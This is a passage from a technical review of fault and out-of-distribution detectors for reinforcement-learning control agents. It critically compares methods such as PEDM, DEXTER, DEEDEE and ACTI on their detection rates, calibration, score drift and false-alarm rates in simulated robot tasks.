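In the companion paper, Hafez and colleagues write that they evaluated 21 agents and excluded five from the detection analyses because the returns in the baseline episodes were too unstable to set limits. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the 168 trials and the t-test on 21 agents reported in the same paper. The later paper gives the same totals and does not mention any exclusion.

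Excluding five of the 21 agents would have left 16 agents and 128 trials. No whole number of detections out of 128 rounds to 89.3% or 44.0%, but 150 and 74 out of all 168 trials do. The published rates therefore appear to come from all 21 agents. Either the researchers did not apply the exclusion to these rates, or they started with 26 agents and misstated the total.

If the 21 agents include some with unstable returns, those agents had wide reward limits, which would have made the reward monitor miss more faults. If the researchers instead removed five of 26 agents, the results apply only to agents with a stable baseline, and the procedure was unsuitable for about one agent in five. The papers also give different training lengths for the SAC agents, about two million steps in the companion paper and three million in the later one.

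### Stated limitations and the earlier robot-arm study

Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the full monitor in only one simulated environment. They chose the bins and window length by trial, and did not study how these choices affect detection in faster or slower systems. They also did not adjust the limits for each type of fault. They leave the correction stage and automatic identification of a fault's source to future work. They consider the lack of a correction stage the most important limitation, and they do not mention false alarms among the limitations.

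The two papers report the same detection results, so neither replicates the other. No other research group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest related evidence comes from an earlier study by three of the same researchers. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) used PPO to train an agent for 200,000 steps to move the hand of a simulated Panda robot arm to a target. They then froze the policy and ran it for another 20,000 steps, adding noise to either the observations or the actions from the halfway point.

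Sensor noise reduced all the information measures and markedly weakened the link between observation and action. Actuator noise mainly reduced how well actions predicted outcomes, but left that link intact. Reid and colleagues conclude that such measures can locate a fault precisely.

The design supports a weaker conclusion. The sensor noise had a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. The arm's workspace was only 1 metre wide in each direction, and the hand counted as reaching its target within 0.1 units, so this fault was severe compared with the 1% noise on HalfCheetah. The baseline covered 2,000 steps, the length of one window, so it could not show how much the measures vary in normal operation. The researchers trained four agents and found qualitatively similar patterns during training, but report detailed results for only one.

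The arm study also bears on the claim that P settles near one third in systems that choose actions. Reid and colleagues did not calculate P, but their table has the quantities needed. At the end of training, the observation and action shared 1.93 bits with the next observation, and the three separate entropies added up to 15.56 bits, which gives a P of 0.12. The counts accumulate throughout training, so they mix early behaviour with that of the finished policy. They also cover 200,000 steps instead of 300, so the small-sample bias that pulls P towards one third should be much smaller.

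## Detectors that learn what normal transitions look like

The monitor in the HalfCheetah trials learned only a mean and a standard deviation for each of its four quantities. Most other stream-based detectors learn more from fault-free recordings. Prediction detectors learn which observation normally comes next and score the prediction error. Window detectors summarise the last few steps with statistics such as each reading's average, and score how unusual the summary is.

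Researchers have tested new detectors of this kind in much the same way. They train an agent in a simulator, record it running without faults, and then introduce a fault partway through an episode. Most report the AUROC for how well the detector separates steps after the fault begins from steps before it.

### A stuck motor

In a simple model of a leg joint, the next speed is v' = 0.5v + u + w, where v is the current speed, u is the torque command, and w is a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a normal stride, the speed swings between −1.5 and 1.5. In one stride, the motor sticks at a torque of 0.6 while the speed is 0.8. The policy commands −0.6 to swing the leg back, so the next speed should be about 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The motor applies 0.6 instead, and the speed becomes 1.0.

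Speeds of 0.8 and 1.0 and a command of −0.6 all occur in every stride, and the joint goes from 0.8 to 1.0 whenever the policy commands 0.6. But after a speed of 0.8 and a command of −0.6, a speed of 1.0 is 12 standard deviations from the expected value, so a model of the transition detects the fault in one step.

If the motor stays stuck, the speed rises to 1.1 and approaches 1.2 until the joint reaches its stop. Every reading remains within the normal range, but the usual swing is missing. A window detector can detect this once its window contains enough of these steps.

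### The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the prediction detector that later work most often uses for comparison. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, reads the observation, the commanded action and the next observation. It works in four steps:

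1. **Recording.** The researchers ran a trained agent for 50 fault-free episodes, which for HalfCheetah is about 42 minutes. They used 45 episodes to train the model and five to set the threshold.
2. **Training.** Five neural networks learn to predict the next observation from the current one and the command. Each gives a mean and a variance for every reading, and the variance represents randomness in the machine. Each network trains on a different random resampling of the recordings, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.
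3. **Scoring.** At every step, the detector draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 possible next observations. The score is the mean squared error of the sample closest to the actual next observation.
4. **Alarm.** The detector flags the transition if the score reaches the threshold.

For the stuck motor, the 1,000 samples would cluster around −0.2, and the one closest to the actual reading would typically be near 0.12, with a squared error of about 0.77. In normal operation, with only one reading to predict, the closest sample usually has a squared error below one millionth.

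Taking the minimum error means one accurate prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. Haider and colleagues found that this worked better than the mean, median or maximum error. They also tried the variance of the samples as the score, which gave the lowest AUROC in all four test environments, between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often make the same wrong prediction after a fault, with too little variance.

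The minimum error is a poor score for small, persistent faults. With an offset of one standard deviation in the cart's actuator, the next position still falls where the model produces many samples. Even with a perfect model, the minimum error would separate faulty from normal steps with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A CUSUM of the same model's residuals would detect the offset in about 15 steps.

### What PEDM detected

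Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on HalfCheetah, CartPole (a cart that balances a pole) and two simulated robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. They made the body heavier, applied a constant external force, or scaled the actions, shifted them or added noise to them. Each fault began at a random time in each of 100 episodes.

For severe faults, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.96 in CartPole, 0.93 in HalfCheetah, 0.90 in Reacher and 0.85 in Pusher. The CartPole result is the most informative because the agent corrected most of the disturbance and its reward fell by only 2%, yet the best rival detector reached just 0.65. In HalfCheetah, a much simpler method did as well as PEDM by measuring the distance from each transition to the most similar ones in the fault-free recordings.

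Access to the action explains only part of PEDM's advantage. When Haider and colleagues gave the action to two of the rival detectors, both performed better in CartPole but about the same in HalfCheetah. If the policy is deterministic and the observation is complete, the observation already determines the action. A model that reads only observations could then learn to expect −0.2 in the stuck-motor example, but it would have to learn how the policy chooses actions as well as how the machine responds to them.

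For changes of about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Haider and colleagues accept this because the changes hardly affected reward. They acknowledge that a machine's dynamics could change drastically without affecting reward, but they did not test such cases.

Choosing a threshold proved difficult. One rule set it at the highest score from the five validation episodes. In HalfCheetah, this gave an F1 score of 0.60, where F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the detector flags. If nearly all the flagged steps were faulty, the detector flagged only about 43% of the faulty steps. This could be enough to catch a lasting fault, which needs only one alarm, but the average may also include faults that the detector never flagged.

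Using the mean validation score as the threshold raised F1 in HalfCheetah to 0.83, but this rule is unsuitable for an alarm. If normal scores followed an exponential distribution, 37% would exceed their mean, causing about seven false alarms a second at 20 steps per second. The test data had about as many faulty steps as normal ones, so F1 gave false alarms far less weight than an operator would.

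PEDM, once the leading method, is now a baseline. A detector from Mittag and colleagues that combines forward and reverse predictions has since scored higher across six environments, and it takes 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

### Forecasts from observations alone

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, published two years before PEDM, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested detectors that forecast observations without using the agent's actions. Their main model is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations and learns a distribution for each reading. The detector draws eight samples from each of five models, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual observation.

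This method used far more data than PEDM, with 10,000 normal trajectories for each of seven environments. Danesh and Fern tested it on eight faults. Four were sensor faults: noise, a reading stuck at zero, a wrong scale and a slow drift. The other four were wind from the left or right, changed gravity, and changes to the agent's body or power.

The model can forecast one step ahead or feed its forecasts back in to forecast further ahead. Forecasting ten steps ahead improved detection of slow sensor drift, which barely changes a reading from one step to the next. For the other sensor faults, one step was usually best. A longer forecast also delays the alarm, because the detector has to wait for the observation it predicted.

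With one-step forecasts, the average AUROC for changes in the dynamics was between 0.78 and 0.87, depending on the environment. The average was higher for sensor faults in six of the seven environments. However, the published figures conflict. A table gives an average of 1.00 over all four sensor faults in three environments, which requires a perfect score for each, but the text describes clearly worse results for sensor drift. Haider and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the original results.

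Danesh and Fern acknowledge that the false-alarm rates were too high for practical use. With a CUSUM to turn scores into alarms, the recurrent model raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, and its average detection latency was 2.6 to 7.3 steps. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 12% of steps would take about eight steps on average to raise its first one, so chance may account for much of the low latency.

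The faults also lowered the average return in HalfCheetah by 24% to 31%, so a reward monitor might have detected them too. Haider and colleagues later tested the recurrent model on their severe faults, where its AUROC was 0.42 to 0.67, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for PEDM.

### Conformal calibration

PEDM's rule of taking the highest validation score has a precise false-alarm rate under one assumption. Suppose a builder has n scores from normal operation and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest. Suppose also that a new normal score and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking each of the n + 1 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold with probability

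(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1),

if there are no ties. With 999 scores and the threshold at the 990th, the false-alarm rate is 10/1,000, or 1% per step. This procedure is known as conformal calibration. The result holds for any score and any distribution of the data, even if the model behind the score is poor.

PEDM's five validation episodes in HalfCheetah contain 5,000 steps. Setting the threshold at the highest of 5,000 exchangeable scores would give one false alarm per 5,001 steps, or about one every four minutes. In Reacher, five episodes contain only 750 steps, so the same rule gives a rate almost seven times as high. Mittag and colleagues use this rule for their version of PEDM in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

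The calculation uses no information about faults, so it cannot guarantee a detection rate. A detector that produced random numbers could pass the same calibration, and it would flag 1% of both normal and faulty steps. When the cart's sensor has a constant offset, every detector likewise flags faulty steps no more often than normal ones.

### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee the detection rate in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector uses conditional variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress the next observation into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with the current observation as additional input. A network trained on normal transitions should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. The action is not an input, so the networks have to learn the combined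 effect of the policy and the machine.

The researchers collect reconstruction errors from normal operation and set the threshold so that a fraction δ of them fall below it. They state that the detector then finds a share 1 − δ of the faults. But 1 − δ is the probability that a normal error exceeds the threshold, so for a single network it is the false-alarm rate. If faulty transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as normal ones, the detection rate is also at least 1 − δ. A guaranteed detection rate of 95% would then come with false alarms on 95% of normal steps.

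Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate causes many false alarms. To reduce them, they use five networks and raise an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold. With δ = 0.05, this rule would still flag 75% to 95% of normal steps, depending on how often the networks' errors reach the threshold together. Requiring agreement can also lower the detection rate below the guaranteed 95%. Their experiments do not test the guarantee, because they report only the AUROC and no results at a fixed threshold.

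Dependent data weaken even the limit on false alarms. Prashant and colleagues calibrate on consecutive steps, which are not exchangeable. Suppose a robot's scores lie between 0 and 10 in nine episodes out of ten, and between 10 and 20 in the tenth, when it falls into an awkward but harmless gait. If a builder calibrates on 999 steps from one ordinary episode and aims for 1% false alarms, the detector will flag 1% of steps in ordinary episodes and every step in the awkward ones, or 10.9% overall.

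Calibrating on whole episodes avoids much of this problem, because separate episodes are closer to exchangeable than successive steps. The builder can record 99 fault-free episodes and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. A new fault-free episode then has a 1% chance of a false alarm. For HalfCheetah, this takes just under an hour and a half of recording. The method still assumes that later normal episodes resemble the recorded ones.

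The detector performed reasonably well. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. They left half of the episodes unchanged, and in the rest they disturbed the actions or drew physical parameters at random from wide ranges. In CartPole, for example, gravity varied from 0.1 to 50, compared with 10 in training. The detector's average AUROC for these changes ranged from 0.73 in Pendulum to 0.81 in the four-legged robot Ant. PEDM scored between 0.65 and 0.80 in the same tests. The detector beat PEDM by 11 percentage points in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, but by less than two in Ant.

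### Time-series features

Detectors that score one transition at a time can miss persistent errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which causes a series of similar errors instead of random ones. Earlier tests had mostly used noise that was independent from step to step.

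Suppose noise enters the cart's position reading, and successive noise values have a correlation of 0.95. A prediction detector's model predicts the next reading from the current one, so most of the noise cancels in the residual. It adds only a twentieth as much variance to the residual as independent noise of the same size would. As the correlation approaches 1, the noise becomes a constant offset, which does not appear in the residual.

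Nasvytis and colleagues built test scenarios in which noise becomes correlated at the onset, either with the previous step or the one before it. The noise affects only the observations in some scenarios and disturbs the machine's actual state in others. Their detector, DEXTER, uses a window of recent observations without the actions. For each reading, it calculates hundreds of statistics over the window, including the median, number of peaks, autocorrelations and frequency content.

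An isolation forest then scores the statistics. This algorithm repeatedly splits the training data at random values of randomly chosen features. Unusual samples take fewer splits to isolate, so they receive higher scores. DEXTER uses one forest per reading and averages their scores. A variant, DEXTER+C, accumulates the scores with a CUSUM, which reduced the number of steps to detection.

DEXTER treats each reading separately, so it cannot directly detect that a joint's motion no longer fits the command or the motion of another joint. It can catch such a fault only if the fault also changes the pattern of at least one reading over time, as the stuck motor does when the joint stops swinging.

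### DEEDEE reduces the features to two

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics per reading with two and kept the isolation forests. One statistic is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window, and s and σ are constants. For the stuck motor, a window of speeds near 1.2 has a small d, so k is close to its maximum. In a normal stride, the speeds in a window differ more and k is lower.

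Neither statistic depends on the order of the earlier values, and Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why DEEDEE can detect correlated noise. A calculation for a reading that consists only of noise suggests that both statistics respond to correlation indirectly. If the correlation between successive values rises from 0 to 0.95 and their variance stays the same, values within a ten-step window become more alike, and the average d falls by 78%. The values also cancel out less in the mean, so its standard deviation almost triples.

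Aljaafari and colleagues trained every detector on 45 episodes and tested it on 100. They added correlated noise to CartPole and Reacher at levels that lowered reward by 1%, 25% or 50%, and applied the faults from the PEDM paper to Reacher and Pusher. The following table averages their AUROC values over the settings in each row.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated sensor noise, CartPole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
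| Correlated sensor noise, Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Correlated state noise, CartPole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Correlated state noise, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Minor faults, Pusher | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Severe faults, Pusher | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Minor faults, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe faults, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE's gain over DEXTER averages 5 percentage points for sensor noise and 9 for state noise. On sensor noise, DEEDEE did better in six of the 12 settings, tied in one and did worse in five, although the paper's text reports seven wins. On the faults from the PEDM paper, DEXTER was slightly better overall, and PEDM was far better than both for severe faults in Reacher.

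The difference in training time is much larger. On 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps, DEEDEE trained in about 2.17 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes, roughly 550 times as long as DEEDEE. Aljaafari and colleagues do not report how many steps DEEDEE needs to detect a fault. They tuned σ on a further 100 episodes. If they tuned it for detection accuracy, those episodes must have included faults, and an operator would not have such episodes for failures nobody anticipated.

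A detector that responds to a fault should do better when the fault is larger, as PEDM did in Reacher. The averages for DEXTER and DEEDEE instead fell slightly from minor to severe faults in both environments, which raises a further doubt. One possible explanation is that their outputs change during every episode, with or without a fault. Haider and colleagues describe how the Pusher arm moves to a stable position and then stays there, so late steps differ from early ones even when nothing is wrong. Comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run at the same time step would show how much of the 0.85 in Pusher comes from the faults.

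## Controlled comparisons of detectors

Mittag and colleagues made two controlled comparisons. *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, covers eight detectors and nine faults in one simulated task. Their later study covers fifteen detectors in six tasks, including a new one called ACTI. Both studies also record when each detector would have raised an alarm. The detectors that best separate faulty steps from normal ones do not always give the earliest warning.

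### What a clock would score

Earlier tests, such as those by Haider et al. and Nasvytis et al., compared the steps after a fault began with the steps before it, so the faulty steps came later in the episode, on average, than the normal ones.

Suppose a program receives no data from the machine and outputs only the current step number. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time, a randomly chosen faulty step has a higher number than a randomly chosen normal one with probability 5/6, so the program has an AUROC of 0.83. If every fault begins at the same step, its AUROC is 1.

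A real detector can behave partly like this program if its scores drift during normal episodes. For example, a lander descends, brakes and touches down, and a model of normal operation may fit one phase worse than another. Suppose a detector's score is 10 at step 100 and 20 at step 300 in every run, with or without a fault. If a fault begins at step 200, comparing scores from before and after it makes the detector look perfect. A matched-time comparison instead compares step 300 of the faulty run with step 300 of a fault-free run with the same seed. Those scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

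The Lyapunov detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* shows how large the effect can be. It finds the stretch of normal operation most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison and 0.539 in the matched-time comparison. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, the detector still scored 0.812. PEDM, the ensemble that scores prediction errors, fell less between the two comparisons, from 0.935 to 0.874.

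Drift can also hide a fault. A density detector, which gives high scores to observations that are rare in normal operation, had an AUROC of 0.376 on the same fault-free runs. Its scores tended to fall as the episode went on, so a before-and-after comparison would understate its response to a fault.

In the later study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect faults in fault-free runs under before-and-after scoring. This does not invalidate PEDM's earlier results, because Haider and colleagues found an AUROC close to 0.5 for very small faults, and strong drift would have raised that figure too.

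The doubt about DEXTER, which did slightly worse on severe faults than on minor ones, also applies to its original tests. Nasvytis and colleagues tested it on five kinds of fault in both CartPole and Reacher. All ten AUROC values for minor faults were between 0.71 and 0.76, and nine of the ten were lower for severe faults. Score drift could explain this. DEXTER's scores did not drift significantly in the later study, but it did not include CartPole or Reacher.

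Matched-time comparison can evaluate detectors but can't serve as an alarm rule, because a machine in service has no fault-free copy to compare it with. It controls only for the time step. At step 300, a healthy lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count such consequences as part of the fault's effect.

### Faults edited into a recording and faults applied live

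*OOD-RL-Bench* uses the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander. The agent receives eight readings: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt, its rate of change, and a contact signal from each leg. It can fire the left, main or right engine, or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, recorded 30 fault-free runs to build the detectors, and recorded 20 runs with each fault. Every fault began at step 166 of 500.

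Five of the nine faults are edits to finished recordings. They add noise to the readings, set some to zero, shuffle some across time, shift them all to a new range, or replace them with older ones. The other four act on the simulator while the policy is running. One leaves an actuator stuck, one multiplies the change of state, one does this only when the policy commands the main engine, and one builds up the multiplication gradually.

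Editing a recording gives every detector the same altered data and prevents the policy's response from complicating the comparison. Mittag and colleagues explain that a fault in an actuator or in the dynamics has to be introduced while the machine is running, because otherwise the recorded states would not follow from the actions the machine executed.

The same objection applies to many sensor faults, because a real policy acts on the faulty reading. For example, if the cart's constant sensor offset occurs live, no detector can find it from the records after onset. If an experimenter instead adds 1 to the positions in a fault-free recording, the readings average 1 and each recorded command equals −0.5 times the reading plus 0.5, which the healthy controller never produces. A detector that compares readings with commands would find this edited fault at the first step.

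Editing recordings may make other faults harder to detect. A policy that receives noisy readings may drive the machine into unfamiliar states, which an edited recording does not contain. Detection rates measured on edited sensor faults are therefore poor estimates of the rates in service, and may be too high or too low depending on the fault.

### Easy and hard faults in LunarLander

For each fault, the following table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC and its average delay. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the maximum delay of 334 steps.

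| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | edited | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | edited | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | edited | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | edited | density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | edited | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
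| Stuck actuator | live | density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Multiplied changes of state | live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Same, main engine only | live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual multiplication | live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each record still contains two real successive observations. Only the action is mismatched, since the policy chose it up to ten steps after those observations. If the engines keep doing the same thing for several steps, even the action may match.

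The AUROC for the main-engine fault is the lowest in the table, partly because it is computed over all steps, while the fault changes only those on which the policy commands that engine. If the policy did so on a quarter of the steps, a detector that separated those steps perfectly but performed at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Such a detector could still be useful, because an operator needs only one good alarm. But PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs with this fault.

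The density detector scored highest on the stuck actuator, even though it uses only observations and not actions, because the repeated engine command soon moved the lander into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues caution that detecting the fault this way does not identify the actuator as the cause.

The figure of 0.927 for multiplied changes of state comes from a large fault. It matches PEDM's result in a separate test at severity 0.8, where each change of state was 2.2 times its normal size. When changes were only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608.

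### Ranking faults and raising alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, but took 272 of the possible 334 steps on average to raise an alarm. The detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

The difference arises because matched-time AUROC compares pairs of scores, while an alarm compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector's score is normally 2 but reaches 9 at touchdown, and a fault doubles every score. At an ordinary step, the faulty run scores 4 and its fault-free twin scores 2, so the ranking is correct. But a threshold at the highest normal score, 9, produces no alarm until touchdown. PEDM used this kind of threshold in the July study.

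In the later study, the researchers set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The tasks and faults also differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole change, since PEDM's average delay in the July study was at least 115 steps for every fault. Delays measured at different false-alarm rates therefore cannot be compared.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same tradeoff for teams of agents that keep learning. One detector flagged changes earlier than others, but its alarms were highly unstable, with roughly 300 before and after the change. The study separately counts repeated alarms after a correct detection, which is useful because an operator has to deal with each one.

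### How ACTI scores a transition

ACTI stands for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. Mittag and colleagues wanted to separate abnormal transitions from those that are merely hard to predict, such as the moment a robot's foot hits the ground. They reasoned that a normal but difficult transition might be about as hard to predict backwards as forwards. Subtracting one difficulty from the other would then leave a clearer signal of a fault. ACTI computes its score in five steps:

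1. **Forward model.** A neural network predicts how the observation will change, given the current observation and the commanded action. The prediction error gives the log-likelihood of the transition, which is higher when the transition is more typical.
2. **Reverse model.** A second network receives the next observation and the same action, and predicts the change back to the current observation. Its error gives a second log-likelihood.
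3. **Contrast.** ACTI subtracts the second log-likelihood from the first.
4. **Calibration.** Twenty fault-free episodes supply the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at each time step. ACTI measures how many standard deviations the current contrast lies from the mean for that step, in either direction.
5. **Smoothing.** The final score is the average of the last 20 results.

For example, suppose the two log-likelihoods at step 300 are −8 and −6, so the contrast is −2. If its normal mean at step 300 is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the result before smoothing is 6.

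Calibrating each time step separately corrects for score drift, but it requires episodes that start and unfold similarly. A gas plant that runs continuously has no such episodes, so its operator would need to calibrate by something other than the time step, such as the load or the time since a restart.

### Choosing severities before testing detectors

PEDM's results in July ranged from 0.608 for a small fault to 0.927 for a large one, which shows that a researcher can influence a comparison by choosing the severities. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues fixed the severities before running any detector. They applied each fault to a trial policy at increasing strengths, measured how much it changed the recorded data, and chose five levels, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce in that task.

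The tasks were LunarLander, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, Humanoid, the two-link pendulum Acrobot and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies for each task and built separate detectors for every policy. They decided in advance to base their main claims on three comparisons: ACTI against PEDM, against a version without the reverse model, and against a version without actions. This design supports much stronger conclusions than that of the July study, in which every result depends on one policy.

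Fixing severities in this way also reduced the number of faults. Of the 54 pairs of fault and task, 15 failed the researchers' checks because the effect shrank as the setting increased, the fault had too few distinct levels, the simulation became unstable, or the condition that activates the fault occurred too rarely or too often. Only four faults passed in all six tasks: noise, readings set to zero, shifted readings and the stuck actuator. The researchers had wanted at least six, but lowered the minimum to four before testing any detector. They base all the main results on these four.

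### Results for fifteen detectors

The following table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The third column gives the share of fault-free steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The researchers measured the delays at a different threshold, which about 5% of fault-free steps exceed.

| Detector | AUROC | Fault-free steps flagged | Delay (steps) |
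|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Error of a single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER with a CUSUM | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 |
| CUSUM of the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI's advantage was largest for weak faults. At the lowest severity, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM, 0.809 for the single forward model and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest severities, ACTI and the other detectors that model transitions differed by 0.01 to 0.02.

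ACTI's reverse model did not produce this advantage. The version with only a forward model had an AUROC about 0.002 higher than the full detector, a difference that could be due to chance, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues suggest that calibration may already remove the shared difficulty that the reverse model was meant to cancel. Another possible reason is that both models learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the reverse model to add information. The researchers recommend the forward-only version.

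Smoothing contributed the most. At the middle severity, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using a single step raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Averaging works well for small, lasting faults. If a fault raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation, a single step gives an AUROC of about 0.64, while an average of 20 independent steps gives 0.94. Calibrating each time step separately, instead of using one mean and standard deviation for the whole episode, raised the AUROC by a further 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps.

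The study used PEDM's original one-step score, without smoothing or calibration. ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 is about the size of the gain from smoothing alone, so a smoothed and calibrated PEDM might close most of the gap. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for smoothing and calibration than for one kind of transition model over another.

The CUSUM's weak result is consistent with the theory behind its optimality, which assumes independent observations. This detector sums deviations in the raw readings, which depend strongly on one another. For example, a lander's height stays above its average for a long time early in the flight, so the sum grows even without a fault. A CUSUM of a transition model's residuals would fit the theory better, but neither study included one.

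### How much the action adds

Including the action as an input raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.010 and shortened its detection delay by about six steps. An earlier trial with a single policy and before-and-after scoring had suggested an AUROC gain of 0.09. The policies were almost deterministic, which limits how much information the action can add.

Reading actions helped much more than average with one fault, delayed readings in LunarLander, which is not among the four in the main results. ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 on this fault, while the version without actions had 0.517, close to chance. The gain from reading actions may therefore be far more than 0.010 for an operator who has to consider faults that disturb only the relation between command and motion.

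### Eleven steps and one false alarm in twenty

ACTI's average delay is 11.1 steps, or about half a second of HalfCheetah's time. But its threshold lets 5% of fault-free steps raise an alarm, or one step per second. Smoothing groups these steps together. If each group lasted 20 steps, a new false alarm would begin every 20 seconds on average, or 180 times an hour, which is too often for most operators to work with.

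Chance alarms may partly explain the short delays, as in Danesh and Fern's tests. A monitor that flagged a random 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average to raise its first alarm. PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps is not much shorter, although strong faults probably caused many immediate alarms. ACTI's result is harder to attribute to chance because its false alarms are likely to come in clusters, with longer gaps between them. The researchers could check this with their existing recordings by measuring the time to the first alarm in the fault-free twins, starting from the step at which the fault began in the paired run.

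False-alarm rates per episode are easier for an operator to use. *Progress Probes $P^2$* measures the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises any alarm, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode. If a 1,000-step episode behaves like 50 independent blocks of 20 steps, a false-alarm rate of 5% per block produces at least one false alarm in 92% of fault-free episodes. Reducing this to 5% of episodes requires a rate of 0.1% per block. The 20 episodes used to set ACTI's threshold contain 1,000 blocks, of which only about one would exceed the new threshold, so setting it reliably would require far more recorded data.

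DEXTER with a CUSUM uses a threshold based on whole episodes. Nasvytis and colleagues set it so that 1% of fault-free validation episodes would raise an alarm. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the highest sums in fault-free episodes. The detector was then above its threshold on 4.2% of fault-free steps, about as often as the others, but these alarms were probably concentrated in a few episodes. Its delay of 131.8 steps was therefore measured under a stricter limit on false alarms than ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps. The table makes it look worse than it would at an equal rate of false alarms per episode.

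The study does not report ACTI's delay at a threshold that an operator could accept. A strict threshold can cause long delays, such as PEDM's 272 steps in July.

### Faults outside the main results

Of the four faults behind the main results, only the stuck actuator is live, and the other three are edits to recordings. The figure of 0.958 is therefore weak evidence of how well ACTI would detect a sensor fault to which the policy responds. Setting readings to zero is also an easy test, because exact zeros are rare in normal data.

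The missing faults include the most common ways for a machine to change gradually. No sudden, gradual or action-dependent fault in the dynamics passed the checks in HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid. The sudden and gradual faults failed because the simulation became unstable at high severities, which is a limitation of overwriting the simulator's state after each step. Other researchers have changed gravity, mass and external forces in HalfCheetah through the simulator's physics, and the same approach could supply the missing faults.

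Most detectors did worse on live changes in the dynamics, which the study reports for the other three tasks. PEDM's published AUROCs for the eight pairs average 0.75, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for the four common faults in the same tasks. ACTI without actions averages 0.82, compared with 0.91 to 0.94. On the gradual fault in LunarLander, no detector exceeded 0.73.

Even the weakest severity may be strong by an operator's standards. The noise can be as large as a reading's normal standard deviation, so a level at 20% of the largest effect means noise of about a fifth of that deviation. The sensor noise in the 168 HalfCheetah trials was only 1% or 3% of an unstated quantity. Neither study by Mittag and colleagues includes two faults at once or noise that is correlated over time.

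## Tests on physical robots and aircraft

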